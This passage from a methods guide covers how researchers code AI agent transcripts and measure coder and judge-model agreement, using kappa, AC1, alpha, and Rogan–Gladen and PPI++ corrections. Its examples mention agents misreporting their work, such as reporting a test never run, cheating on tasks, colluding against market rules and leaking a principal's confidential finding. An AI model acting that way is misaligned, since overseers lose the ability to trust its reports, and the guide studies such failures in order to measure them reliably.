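This caveat affects the paper's main conclusion that agents lack a "metacognitive loop" for checking and revising their own work. The judge found the most common pattern in the corpus, "uncorrected self-awareness", in 82.5% of runs, but this pattern belongs to the lower-confidence group. It does leave written evidence, because the agent names a serious flaw in its review but doesn't change its conclusion. However, a neighbouring pattern, "unremediated adversarial evidence", looks almost identical. In the paper's example, the agent admits in its review that the dataset it invented may have guaranteed the result, and again it doesn't change its conclusion. One pattern counts as a failure of depth and the other as a failure of integrity. Experts can learn to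 apply such a distinction consistently after five rounds of practice even if it isn't useful.

### Adjudication and minority readings

Adjudication turns several coders' labels into one. In Liu and colleagues' study, the two coders on each case first tried to reconcile their labels. Fewer than 8% of cases remained unresolved, and these went to a group discussion in which a senior author with over ten years' experience of automated repair made the final decision. This order is sensible because the senior author's habits affect only a few labels.

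Two people settled most of the coders' disagreements in private. Coders rarely pick the same step in a long agent run by chance, so a kappa of about 0.75 implies that they first picked different steps in roughly a quarter of cases. The finished dataset gives every case a single "gold" label, so a user can't tell which labels were obvious and which were disputed.

An outvoted coder sometimes has the more useful idea. For example, the codebook entry in the previous section counts a passing test as weak confirmation if its only date is 05/05/2025. A coder might object that most programmers would have trusted that test and that whoever wrote it is at fault. If the team outvotes this coder, the label implies that the agent should be changed, and the record omits the suggestion to repair the test.

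Discussion also favours whoever is more senior or more stubborn. Coders should therefore record why they change a label. The new label is better if a colleague pointed out a line the coder had missed, but if the coder simply gave way, both labels should stay in the file. Keeping the original labels does no harm, whichever school of grounded theory the team follows.

Using each coder's labels, a researcher might report that both coders found a behaviour in 12% of runs and at least one found it in 19%, which shows how far the result depends on who read the transcripts. If disagreements cluster in one category, its definition is suspect, but if they cluster in one model's transcripts, that model may write so little reasoning text that coders have to guess.

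Using a single expert coder, as in the error-analysis procedure that Husain and Shankar teach, avoids the need to get several coders to agree. Two checks on the expert's coding take little effort. The expert can recode about twenty runs after a few weeks without looking at the old labels, which reveals drift but not a consistent bias. A colleague can then apply the written codebook to the same runs, which is more likely to expose that bias.

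### Transfer to new systems

Agreement between coders on transcripts from a new system shows that they can apply the old categories there, but the categories may still miss some of what happens. Two coders who both find none of MAST's 14 failure modes in a transcript count as agreeing, even if the agent failed seriously in a way that isn't on the list.

Shekkizhar and colleagues' work gives some idea of what MAST would miss. They studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different principals (the people or organisations they represent), such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had private files and instructions, whereas the agents studied for MAST worked for one principal on a shared task. The researchers derived 20 failure modes and compared each with its nearest equivalent in MAST.

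| Relation to MAST | Modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs in both settings | 5 | The agent files its result before another agent has replied (MAST: premature termination) |
| More acute than in MAST | 6 | The agent never contacts another that holds material it needs (MAST: failure to ask for clarification) |
| Changes its meaning | 2 | The agent discloses what its principal would keep private (MAST: information withholding) |
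| No counterpart | 7 | Buyers' agents collude against the rules of a market |

In the other direction, three MAST modes have no counterpart: repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets.

The failure modes whose meaning changes are the most dangerous when reusing a codebook, because coders will apply them without noticing a problem. In one run, a vendor's agent and a client's agent negotiated compensation for a service failure. They filed matching records for $24,000 and passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had revealed a confidential finding about who caused part of the failure. A coder looking for MAST's "information withholding" would have missed this disclosure, because the agent shared information it should have withheld.

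The count of seven new modes is uncertain. Shekkizhar and colleagues made the comparison themselves and call it approximate. They report no measure of agreement between coders for the comparison or for the taxonomy, which relied heavily on automated tagging. One of the seven is an agent that wrongly concludes it has no web access because one of its tools refused a request. They class this as specific to agents with separate principals, but a lone agent could easily make the same mistake. The models were also newer than those used for MAST, so some of the differences may come from the models and not the setting. Collusion and leaked secrets are still real gaps, since there was no reason to include them in a codebook built from agents on the same side.

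MAST also misses some failures when agents produce files. Fei and colleagues point out that taxonomies built from conversations can't capture a report that contradicts the code behind it, because the contradiction appears only in the files.

Before reusing a codebook on a new system, researchers should therefore open-code a small random sample from that system without consulting the codebook, then try to place each new code in an existing category. If a code doesn't fit any category, the codebook is missing something. If it fits only by name, like the vendor's disclosure, it needs a new definition before researchers start counting.

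## Measuring agreement between coders

When several people apply the same codebook to the same runs, researchers usually summarise their agreement in one number, most often Cohen's kappa. Kappa is easy to misread because its value depends on how common the behaviour is, how many categories the codebook has and how the researchers divided the runs into units, as well as on the coders' actual agreement.

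### Kappa for one code

Suppose coders A and B each read 100 runs and decide whether the category "accepts weak confirmation" applies.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A says no | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 55 = 85 runs, so the observed agreement is 0.85. But two people who labelled the runs without reading them would also agree on some. A says yes to 40% of the runs and B to 35%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.40 × 0.35 = 14% of the runs and no to 0.60 × 0.65 = 39%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.53. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders achieved:

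κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.68

Kappa's baseline for chance agreement is a convention, since a coder who hesitates over a transcript doesn't answer at random at a fixed rate. This baseline can produce a higher kappa for coders who differ more about how common a behaviour is. For example, suppose two pairs of coders each agree on 60 of 100 runs. In the first pair, A says yes to 60 runs and B to 70, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, A says yes to 60 and B to only 30, and kappa is 0.26. The second pair's kappa is higher because coders with such different rates would agree less often by chance. Researchers should therefore report each coder's rate beside the kappa.

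### When the behaviour is rare

The table below compares the code above with one for a rarer behaviour, such as deleting a user's file.

| | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes / only A / only B / both no | 30 / 10 / 5 / 55 | 2 / 4 / 4 / 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement, as kappa defines it | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
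| Agreement on yes | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on no | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The coders agree on more runs for the rare code, but kappa falls by more than half. Each coder marks the code absent in 94% of runs, so they would agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 of runs by chance. Their agreement could exceed chance by at most 0.113, and it exceeded chance by 0.033. Statisticians call this drop in kappa for rare codes the prevalence problem.

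AC1, a coefficient from the statistician Kilem Gwet, calculates chance agreement differently, as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average rate of yes answers. Here π = 0.06, so chance agreement is 0.11. It is highest when half the runs show the behaviour and shrinks as the behaviour becomes rarer, so AC1 stays close to the observed agreement for rare behaviours.

AC1, which some researchers use as a remedy for a low kappa, can stay high even when coders find none of the same cases. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the coders never both marked the behaviour as present, each marked it alone in 4, and neither marked it in 92. Observed agreement would still be 0.92 and AC1 would still be 0.91, while kappa would drop to −0.04. Researchers studying a rare behaviour need to know whether two people can find the same cases, and AC1 is barely affected by whether they do.

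Agreement on "yes" measures this directly. It is twice the number of runs both coders marked, divided by the total number of yes answers from both coders, which gives 4/12 = 0.33 for the rare code. It is best to report kappa, the agreement on "yes" and on "no", and the four counts, from which readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer. Prevalence alone would make the coding look perfectly reproducible, because both coders find the behaviour in 6% of runs, but they agree on only two of the ten runs that either of them marked.

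### More coders, missing labels and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa works only for two coders who have both labelled every run. Other coefficients cover other designs.

| Coefficient | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two coders label every run, and the categories have no order |
| Weighted kappa | The same two coders use an ordered scale |
| Fleiss' kappa | Every run has the same number of labels, usually three or more, though not necessarily from the same people |
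| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of coders, with or without missing labels, on ordered or unordered categories |

For each run, Fleiss' kappa measures agreement as the share of coder pairs that agree. With three coders, a unanimous run scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. Suppose three coders label 100 runs. All three say yes to 30, all three say no to 55, and they split on the other 15, with two yes votes on ten of those and one on five. Average agreement is (85 + 15/3)/100 = 0.90. Of the 300 labels, 115 are yes, so chance agreement is 0.53 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.79.

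Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the two tables above, alpha is 0.68 and 0.29, the same as Cohen's kappa to two decimals, so switching to alpha doesn't solve the prevalence problem. Its advantage is that it can use every run with at least two labels. Liu and colleagues assigned only two of their four coders to each case, and could have used alpha to report agreement across all four as one value instead of a range of kappas.

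On an ordered scale, such as Dubois and colleagues' four levels of refusal, some disagreements are worse than others. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between neighbouring levels the same as one between the two extremes. Weighted kappa and the ordered version of alpha give larger disagreements more weight. The weights are commonly squared distances, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

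### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often describe a kappa as "substantial" or "almost perfect". These labels come from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.41–0.60 is moderate, 0.61–0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) reports that other works had cited this scale about 46,000 times, although Landis and Koch called it "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff wrote that researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions. Fleiss called values above 0.75 excellent and those between 0.40 and 0.75 fair to good. The 0.68 from the first table is therefore substantial by Landis and Koch's scale, barely enough for a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's, and fair to good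 by Fleiss's.

A fixed threshold is also harder to reach in some coding tasks than in others. Suppose each coder labels 85% of runs correctly, whatever the right answer is, and their mistakes are independent. If the behaviour occurs in half the runs, kappa will be about 0.49. If it occurs in 5%, kappa will be about 0.15. With ten equally common categories instead of a yes-or-no choice, kappa will be about 0.69. Equally accurate coders can therefore score anywhere from "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, so the kappa of 0.89 for the nine categories in *AgentRx* isn't comparable with a kappa for a single yes-or-no code.

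Researchers can also justify almost any agreement score after calculating it. One paper in McDonald and colleagues' review defended a kappa of 0.54 as a sign that its codebook was "not too restrictive". McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers set and justify a target in advance, and perhaps preregister it.

A good justification depends on how the researcher will use the labels. A low kappa may be acceptable if a person will check every flagged run anyway. Comparing agents requires higher agreement. In the first table, coder A finds the behaviour in 40% of runs and coder B in 35%. If A had coded all of one agent's runs and B all of another's, a five-point difference between the agents could come entirely from the coders.

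### How uncertain a kappa is

A kappa from a sample of runs has a margin of error, which many papers leave out. With *n* independent runs, an approximate standard error is

SE = √(observed × (1 − observed) / *n*) / (1 − chance)

For the first table, the standard error is 0.036 / 0.47 = 0.076, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.68. In the next table, the proportions stay the same and only the number of runs changes.

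| Runs coded by both | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.30 to 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.41 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.53 to 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.61 to 0.76 |

An estimate of kappa from 15 runs is very imprecise. The confidence interval formula is unreliable with so few runs (it gives an upper limit above 1, which is impossible), but a small example also shows the imprecision. If two coders both say yes to 5 of the 15 runs, both say no to 8, and each says yes to one run that the other codes no, kappa is 0.72. If one coder then changes a single yes to no, kappa can fall to 0.57.

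Estimating kappa reliably takes many more runs when a code is rare. The rare code above was checked on 100 runs, but its kappa depends mostly on the ten that at least one coder marked. If both coders had marked two of the eight disputed runs, giving counts of 4, 3, 3 and 90, kappa would have been 0.54 instead of 0.29.

The formula also assumes that the labels are independent, but labels within the same run are not. Two coders who read the agent's plan differently at step 3 may disagree at every step that follows from it. Suppose they label 100 runs of 40 steps each. If agreement on any two steps of the same run has a correlation of only 0.1, the 4,000 steps carry about as much information as 4,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 816 independent ones. The correct interval is then about 2.2 times as wide as the one the formula gives.

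A better method is to resample whole runs. The researcher draws 100 runs at random from the 100 in the sample, allowing repeats, and keeps all the steps and both coders' labels for each. They recalculate kappa, repeat the procedure about 2,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the sample includes repeated attempts at the same task, they should resample tasks instead. This method can't make up for a small sample, because resampling fifteen runs adds no new ones.

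### Several labels for the same run

Coders often give one run several labels. Suppose coder A chooses "accepts weak confirmation" and "misreports its work", and coder B chooses only the first. A strict comparison counts this as a disagreement, although they agree on one label. Krippendorff's alpha can give partial credit if it uses a distance based on how much the two sets of labels overlap. This is a useful summary, but a separate yes-or-no table for each category is better for repairing the codebook because it shows which definition is causing disagreement.

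Pooling all those yes-or-no decisions into one table can be badly misleading. In the example below, the coders agree no better than chance on either code.

| | Both yes | Only A | Only B | Both no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common code | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare code | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| Both codes pooled | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.64 |

The pooled kappa is "substantial" only because both coders know that one behaviour is common and the other is rare, and they could have reached it without reading a transcript. A single kappa for a long list of failure modes, such as MAST's 14, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers pooled the decisions.

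When coders have to choose exactly one category per run, the overall kappa is a weighted average of the individual categories' kappas. It can't be above zero when every category's kappa is zero, as a pooled kappa can, but strong agreement on a clear, frequent category can still hide weak agreement on a vague, infrequent one. In both designs, the researcher should report every category separately, with its counts, and mark those with too few cases to judge.

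### Agreement on where an incident starts

Coders often have to record what happened in a transcript and where. Requiring them to choose exactly the same step can be too strict. In the date-parser run, one coder might place the decisive mistake at step 4, where the agent guesses that a timezone problem is the cause, and another at step 5, where it edits the file based on that guess. Both coders have probably understood the run the same way.

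A tolerance window counts choices within one or two steps of each other as a match. This makes accidental matches more likely, especially in short runs. The table shows how often two people would match if each picked a step at random.

| Length of run | Same step | Within one step | Within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 33% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 steps | 10% | 28% | 44% |
| 50 steps | 2% | 6% | 10% |

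A window of two steps is therefore reasonable for a run of 50 steps but meaningless for a run of three, the median length for one system in *AgentRx*. Researchers should fix the window before coding, report the exact match beside it, and give the agreement expected by chance for runs of those lengths. The true chance level is usually higher than in the table because real coders don't pick steps uniformly. They may favour the first error or the last few messages.

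Two codes should count as a match only if they agree in category as well as position. In the date-parser run, step 10 (taking an unrelated pass as confirmation) and step 12 (reporting a check that the agent never ran) are two steps apart but are different failures. Widening the window also won't resolve disagreements about definitions, such as whether the critical failure step in that run is step 4 or step 12.

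Kappa is also hard to apply when coders mark incidents freely, because there is no natural count of the places where neither coder found anything. Treating every step as a unit provides a count, but it adds thousands of easy agreements and brings back the prevalence problem. Agreement on yes doesn't use that count, so it is the better measure here. If A marks 20 incidents, B marks 25 and 15 of them match, agreement on yes is (2 × 15) / (20 + 25) = 0.67. The researcher can then report the median distance between matched incidents and how often the coders gave them the same category.

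### Whether grounded theory needs these statistics at all

Many qualitative researchers would object to measuring agreement between coders. McDonald and colleagues examined 251 papers that described an analysis of qualitative data, all published between 2016 and 2018 at two leading conferences on how people use computers. Only 32 reported an agreement statistic, while 139 described some way of reaching agreement. Of the 44 papers that claimed to use grounded theory or a grounded approach, six reported a statistic.

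McDonald and colleagues conclude that grounded theory "rarely, if ever" requires an agreement coefficient. In grounded theory, codes are a step towards a theory, which the researcher tests by comparing incidents and looking for new cases. None of the method's founding texts requires a coefficient. McDonald and colleagues add that two coders can agree on a code and still understand it differently, and that pressure to agree can exclude minority perspectives.

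Charmaz's position goes back to the beginnings of grounded theory. In *The pursuit of quality in grounded theory*, Charmaz and Thornberg recall that Glaser and Strauss refused to have qualitative work judged by the quantitative standards of objectivity, validity, reliability and replicability, which they thought would inhibit theorising. Charmaz and Thornberg argue that grounded theory still needs its own criteria. For Charmaz, a credible study requires researchers to have enough data, compare it systematically, and examine their own assumptions.

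One of their examples shows why the last requirement matters. Elizabeth Hordge-Freeman studied Black women in Brazil who had grown up as adopted daughters in white families, several of whom had worked for those families without pay for over 40 years. She first wanted to expose the families as "monstrous". After examining her anger, she changed her questions to learn what constrained the women's lives, and she took the women's interpretations more seriously. A second coder who shared her anger would have agreed with her first reading, and she would have had no reason to reconsider it after seeing a high kappa.

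Other researchers defend the statistics. O'Connor and Joffe (2020) argue in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* that assessing agreement can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. McDonald and colleagues also accept measuring agreement when coders divide the material between them, apply codes chosen in advance, report how often something occurs, want others to repeat the study, or need to guard against confirmation bias. Most agent studies meet at least one of these conditions, usually because they report frequencies.

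One of their exceptions, that a yes-or-no code probably needs only one coder, transfers poorly to transcripts. They skipped the statistic when recording whether a paper mentioned a given practice, which was reasonable because anyone can search a paper for a mention. "Accepts weak confirmation" is also a yes-or-no code, but to apply it the coder has to work out what a test could have detected.

Much of the dispute goes away if researchers separate making codes from applying them. Coders who are making codes have no shared list of categories and often no shared units, so they can't build the agreement table that kappa requires. Their codes should differ, because the differences show what one of them missed or assumed. Once the team freezes the codebook and uses it to claim, for example, that a behaviour occurs in 35% of runs, it is using the codes to measure. Unexplained differences between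 coders are then measurement error, whichever school of grounded theory the team follows.

Studies often move from developing codes to applying them without marking the change. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) interviewed 22 people who had chatted with an AI companion for about a month. They open-coded six interviews, wrote a codebook with decision rules, and applied it to the rest. Two researchers coded every interview independently and then discussed their codes until they agreed fully. They chose not to calculate an agreement statistic because they found the negotiation more valuable in exploratory work. That is a good reason for the first six interviews, but they also report counts, such as 11 of 22 participants testing the chatbot's capabilities. Since they already had two independent sets of labels, calculating agreement before the discussion would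 have taken almost no extra work and would have shown how much those counts depended on the negotiation.

An agreement coefficient is meaningful only for material that the coders labelled separately before discussing it, according to *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a university teaching page. Having a second coder isn't enough by itself. Halpin (2025) notes in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* that many researchers assume several coders improve validity by limiting subjectivity.

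Researchers may also report kappa mainly to satisfy reviewers. McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, studied how 919 publications cite the 2019 paper and found interpretive commitments alongside expectations about coding, agreement and validation. They want researchers to show how they reached their understanding instead of relying on "pseudo-quantitative coding practices". For a study of agents, this means publishing the memos and disputed cases as well as the coefficient, because kappa doesn't show why a category exists or what it left out.

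### Comparing open codes with the team's pool

A team may still want to know whether one coder is overlooking things during open coding. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, propose comparing each coder's codes with a merged list from the whole team. Their software combines the lists and merges codes with similar labels, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. A language model then writes a definition for each code from its label and examples, and the software repeats the merging with the definitions included. It calculates four measures for each coder:

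- **Coverage** is how much of the pooled list the coder found. Codes that more coders found count for more.
- **Overlap** is the same comparison after removing the coder's own contribution from the pool.
- **Novelty** concerns the codes that nobody else found.
- **Divergence** is how far the coder's distribution of codes differs from that of the others.

Ignoring weights, suppose a team's pool has 20 codes and one coder found 14 of them, including three that nobody else found. The coder's coverage is 14/20, or 70%. The other coders' pool has 17 codes, and this coder found 11 of them, so the overlap is 11/17, or about 65%. The other three codes are novel, and the team should read them first.

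Chen and colleagues tested the measures on 127 messages between the designers of an educational physics program and teachers who used it. Four people and four versions of a language-model coder had coded the messages. The researchers then replaced one of the model coders with deliberately faulty versions. A coder instructed to produce too many codes reached 79% coverage, while its divergence hardly changed (67% against 65% for the original). A coder given an unrelated conversation fell to 36% coverage and 16% overlap, and its divergence rose to 76%.

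The measures can therefore detect a coder who has gone badly wrong, but they are less suited to ranking competent coders. A coder can raise coverage by writing more codes. High novelty may reflect an insight or a mistake, and only someone who reads the transcript can tell which. The pool also contains only what this team noticed, so a behaviour that everyone missed doesn't lower anyone's score.

The merging step also needs checking. When Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to merge codes, coverage and overlap were about 4–6% higher than with three other models, although the best and worst coders stayed the same. With agent transcripts, the software could merge similarly worded codes that a coder had separated on purpose, such as "names a cause without seeing the test fail" and "edits on an unchecked guess".

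### Why agreement isn't validity

McDonald and colleagues define reliability as the degree to which a measure gives the same answer, and validity as the degree to which it gives the correct one, so coders can be reliable and still be wrong. Suppose two people code the date-parser run from its final message alone, in which the agent says it ran the date tests and they passed. Both will record that the agent tested its fix, in perfect agreement, but the full transcript shows that no such test took place.

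Disagreement sets a minimum on error. If each run has one correct label, at least one of the two coders must be wrong on each of the 15 disputed runs in the first table, so they average at least 7.5 errors each per 100 runs. Their error rate could be much higher, since both could be wrong on any of the 85 runs they agreed on. Shared errors are likely when coders have trained together, read the same persuasive reasoning text, or followed the same faulty definition. Adding more coders with the same training won't reveal these errors.

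Testing validity requires evidence from outside the coding, which an experiment can supply for some categories. To test "accepts weak confirmation", a researcher can take a dozen runs that both coders marked, restore the original bug in each, and rerun the agent's check. If the check still passes, it can't detect the bug, and the coders were right to call it weak. If it fails, they were wrong about that run even though they agreed.

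## Having a language model apply the codebook

Two people can apply a frozen codebook to a few hundred runs but not to 10,000, so researchers often use a judge model to label the rest. Judge models also make errors, and when a behaviour is rare, the judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases.

### Setting up the judge

The judge needs the codebook entry with its examples, the agent's instructions and the numbered transcript. It is safest to ask about one category at a time. For "accepts weak confirmation", the prompt could request these items in order:

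1. the step number of the check, with a short quotation from its output
2. the step number where the agent treats its change as working, with a quotation
3. a sentence on whether the check would have come out differently if the change were wrong
4. a label: yes, no or unclear

Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the judge for its explanation before its label. They also recommend having it cite lines from the transcript, because judges sometimes describe things that aren't there. A script can confirm that each quotation occurs at the cited step, which catches invented quotations but not misreadings of real ones. Some judges continue the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so the prompt should mark where the transcript begins and ends.

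Asking a separate question for each category is expensive (MAST would need 14 per run), and Dubois and colleagues list its effect on accuracy as an open question. But it lets a researcher measure and fix one category without affecting the others. People can read the runs that the judge labels "unclear". If nobody has time to read them, the researcher can report a range. For example, if the judge labels 8% of runs "yes" and 4% "unclear", its figure is between 8% and 12%.

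CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a different design. Three models each review the whole transcript for several categories of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for unexpected cases. Each model cites message numbers and rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports detections whose confidence averages at least 5. The models also see the original score and the intended solution. A shortcut is hard to recognise without knowing the intended solution, but knowing the outcome can bias a judge, so the score should stay hidden for most categories other than cheating.

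People need to label two sets of runs without seeing the judge's answers. The researcher uses the development set to improve the prompt, and leaves the test set alone until the prompt is final. The test set has to include runs the judge didn't flag, or the judge's misses won't show up. Researchers can easily reuse a test set by accident. In Dubois and colleagues' worked example, a judge that classified refusals was 99% correct across four labels on 400 samples. The researchers then noticed agents that gave up by calling a task unsolvable, widened a definition to cover them, and compared the new version with the same validation set. Widening the definition was sensible, but the final version then needs to be tested on fresh runs, just as a revised codebook does.

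### The judge used for MAST

Cemri and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 as a judge for MAST, first with only the definitions and then with examples from their human-labelled data.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity, or recall (share of real cases flagged) | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Specificity (share of absent cases left unflagged) | 0.94 | 0.97 |
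| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The paper doesn't report specificity, but it can be calculated from the other figures. Examples helped the judge find more failures and raise fewer false alarms.

The test used only 21 human-labelled transcripts, which gives at most 294 yes-or-no decisions across the 14 modes. The reported figures imply that the human label was yes in about one in six of these, so the sensitivity of 0.77 is estimated from fewer than 50 real cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. That sensitivity also pools all the modes, so it doesn't show how well the judge recognises any of the five that each make up less than 3% of the failures in the full dataset.

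### Whether newer models do better

Nobody seems to have published newer models' scores on the same human labels. The closest work is *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026), which used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 1,828 runs, 1,048 of them from MAST's data, but for a different kind of error, local ones that didn't decide the outcome. Two people audited 45 runs. Both accepted 64 of Gemini's 73 labels, and they never both rejected the same one. It is harder to establish how many errors Gemini missed, because the auditors found 21 more but only five were on both their lists. Gemini found about 75% of the errors if all 21 are counted, or about 93% if only those five are.

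Other recent results don't show steady progress. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, had two experts label 200 failed runs with 12 failure modes. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.51 against the final labels. That is lower than o1's 0.77, but the runs and the codebook were different. Six of the modes were also hard to label, with kappa below 0.5, so the researchers merged them into "Others" in their chart. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reuses MAST and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main failure mode of each run. This is raw agreement on a single label, so it can't be compared with a kappa for 14 yes-or-no decisions.

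Dubois and colleagues advise using the most recent models, which is a reasonable starting point but doesn't replace testing the model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people more than the much larger GPT-5.2-pro did about whether a model mentions a given influence in its reasoning.

A judge's kappa means little without a comparable kappa between people on the same material. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled 100 agent runs without seeing the judge's answers. On one dimension, the judge's kappa with their majority vote was 0.71, while the experts' kappa with one another was only 0.40. This gap doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert, because a majority vote removes many individual slips and is therefore easier to agree with than any one person. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of chatbot replies, more fairly compared the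 judge with individual annotators and found a kappa of 0.71 between judge and person and 0.76 between people.

### Why rare behaviours look common

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 10,000 runs for a behaviour that occurs in 3% of them.

| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 231 | 69 | 300 |
| Behaviour absent | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
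| Total | 716 | 9,284 | 10,000 |

The judge flags the behaviour in 7.2% of runs, more than twice the true rate, and only 32% of those flags are correct. Most are wrong because even a 5% error rate produces many false flags across the 9,700 runs without the behaviour.

The errors also shrink the reported differences between agents. If a second agent shows the behaviour in 6% of runs, the judge will flag 9.3%. One agent shows the behaviour twice as often as the other, but its reported rate is only 30% higher.

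### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Write *p* for the share of runs the judge flags, π for the true share, *se* for sensitivity and *sp* for specificity. The flags consist of real cases and false alarms:

*p* = *se* × π + (1 − *sp*) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for judge models:

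π = (*p* + *sp* − 1) / (*se* + *sp* − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0716 − 0.05) / 0.72 = 0.03, which is the correct rate. In practice, *se* and *sp* are estimated from a limited number of human labels. With the same 7.2% flag rate, the corrected rate would be 5.6% if the specificity were really 0.97, and 0.2% if it were 0.93.

An approximate standard error is

SE = √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)² *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m₀* + π² *se*(1 − *se*)/*m₁* ] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)

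where *n* is the number of runs the judge labelled, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of human-labelled runs without and with the behaviour. With *n* = 2,000, *m₀* = 200 and *m₁* = 50, the estimate is 3% plus or minus 4.4 points. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 86% of the variance, so it would help most to label more runs without the behaviour. With 1,000 of them the margin falls to 2.5 points.

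The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, *se* + *sp* − 1, is small, which happens when the judge is not much better than guessing (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). In *Catching One in Five* (2026), for example, a judge evaluating customer-transaction agents found only about a fifth of the defects. In one setting it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a rate from zero flags. Where it did flag something, a reported rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%.

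*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper make the same point. The judge was right on 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. To get the interval, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, much as one would resample whole runs for a kappa, and redrew the judge's two error rates each time. The formula can return a negative rate when the judge flags fewer runs than its false-alarm rate alone would predict. The researchers set such estimates to zero.

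### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Newer methods start from the human labels and use the judge to sharpen them. People label a random sample of the runs, and the judge labels everything. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives one such method, PPI++, in this form:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the other runs − judge's rate in the sample)

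Suppose people find the behaviour in 4% of the sample and the judge flags 8% of it. The judge flags only 7.2% of the other runs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many cases. With λ = 1 the estimate drops to 3.2%, and with λ = 0 the judge has no effect and the estimate stays at 4%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight.

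The gain is modest for rare behaviours. With the error rates above and a behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs, adding unlimited judge labels helps only as much as collecting about 30% more human labels. If the behaviour occurred in half the runs, adding them would help more than doubling the number of human labels.

The table compares ways to use about 250 human readings on a corpus of 2,000 runs when the true rate is 3%. The margins are approximate because there are so few real cases.

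| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Read 250 random runs and ignore the judge | ±2.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with 50 runs that show the behaviour and 200 that don't | ±4.4 points |
| PPI++ with 250 random runs | ±1.9 points |
| Read all 143 or so flagged runs and about 107 random unflagged ones | ±1.6 points |

The last method is the stratified estimate from the section on choosing transcripts, with the judge's labels as the strata. It also gives the researcher most of the real cases to read, which is usually more useful to a grounded-theory study than a slightly narrower interval. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst here, and finding 50 genuine cases to estimate the judge's sensitivity would take far more than 50 readings. A keyword search would find cases faster, but it would probably find the obvious ones, which would make the judge's sensitivity look too high.

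Rogan–Gladen lets researchers measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every agent. This assumes the judge errs at the same rates on each, which is doubtful when one agent explains every step and another writes almost nothing. *CheckerBench* (2026), which asks agents to write programs that find bugs in code, makes this kind of assumption easy to check by reporting every cell of its comparison between the judge and people. The pooled kappa is high, at 0.85, but the counts give specificities from 0.81 to 0.97 across its six groups of 100 items. Even a much smaller gap could mislead. If specificity were 0.97 on one agent's runs and 0.93 on another's, and both showed a behaviour in 3% of runs, the judge would report 5% for the first and 9% for the second.

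### When a model drafts and people finalise

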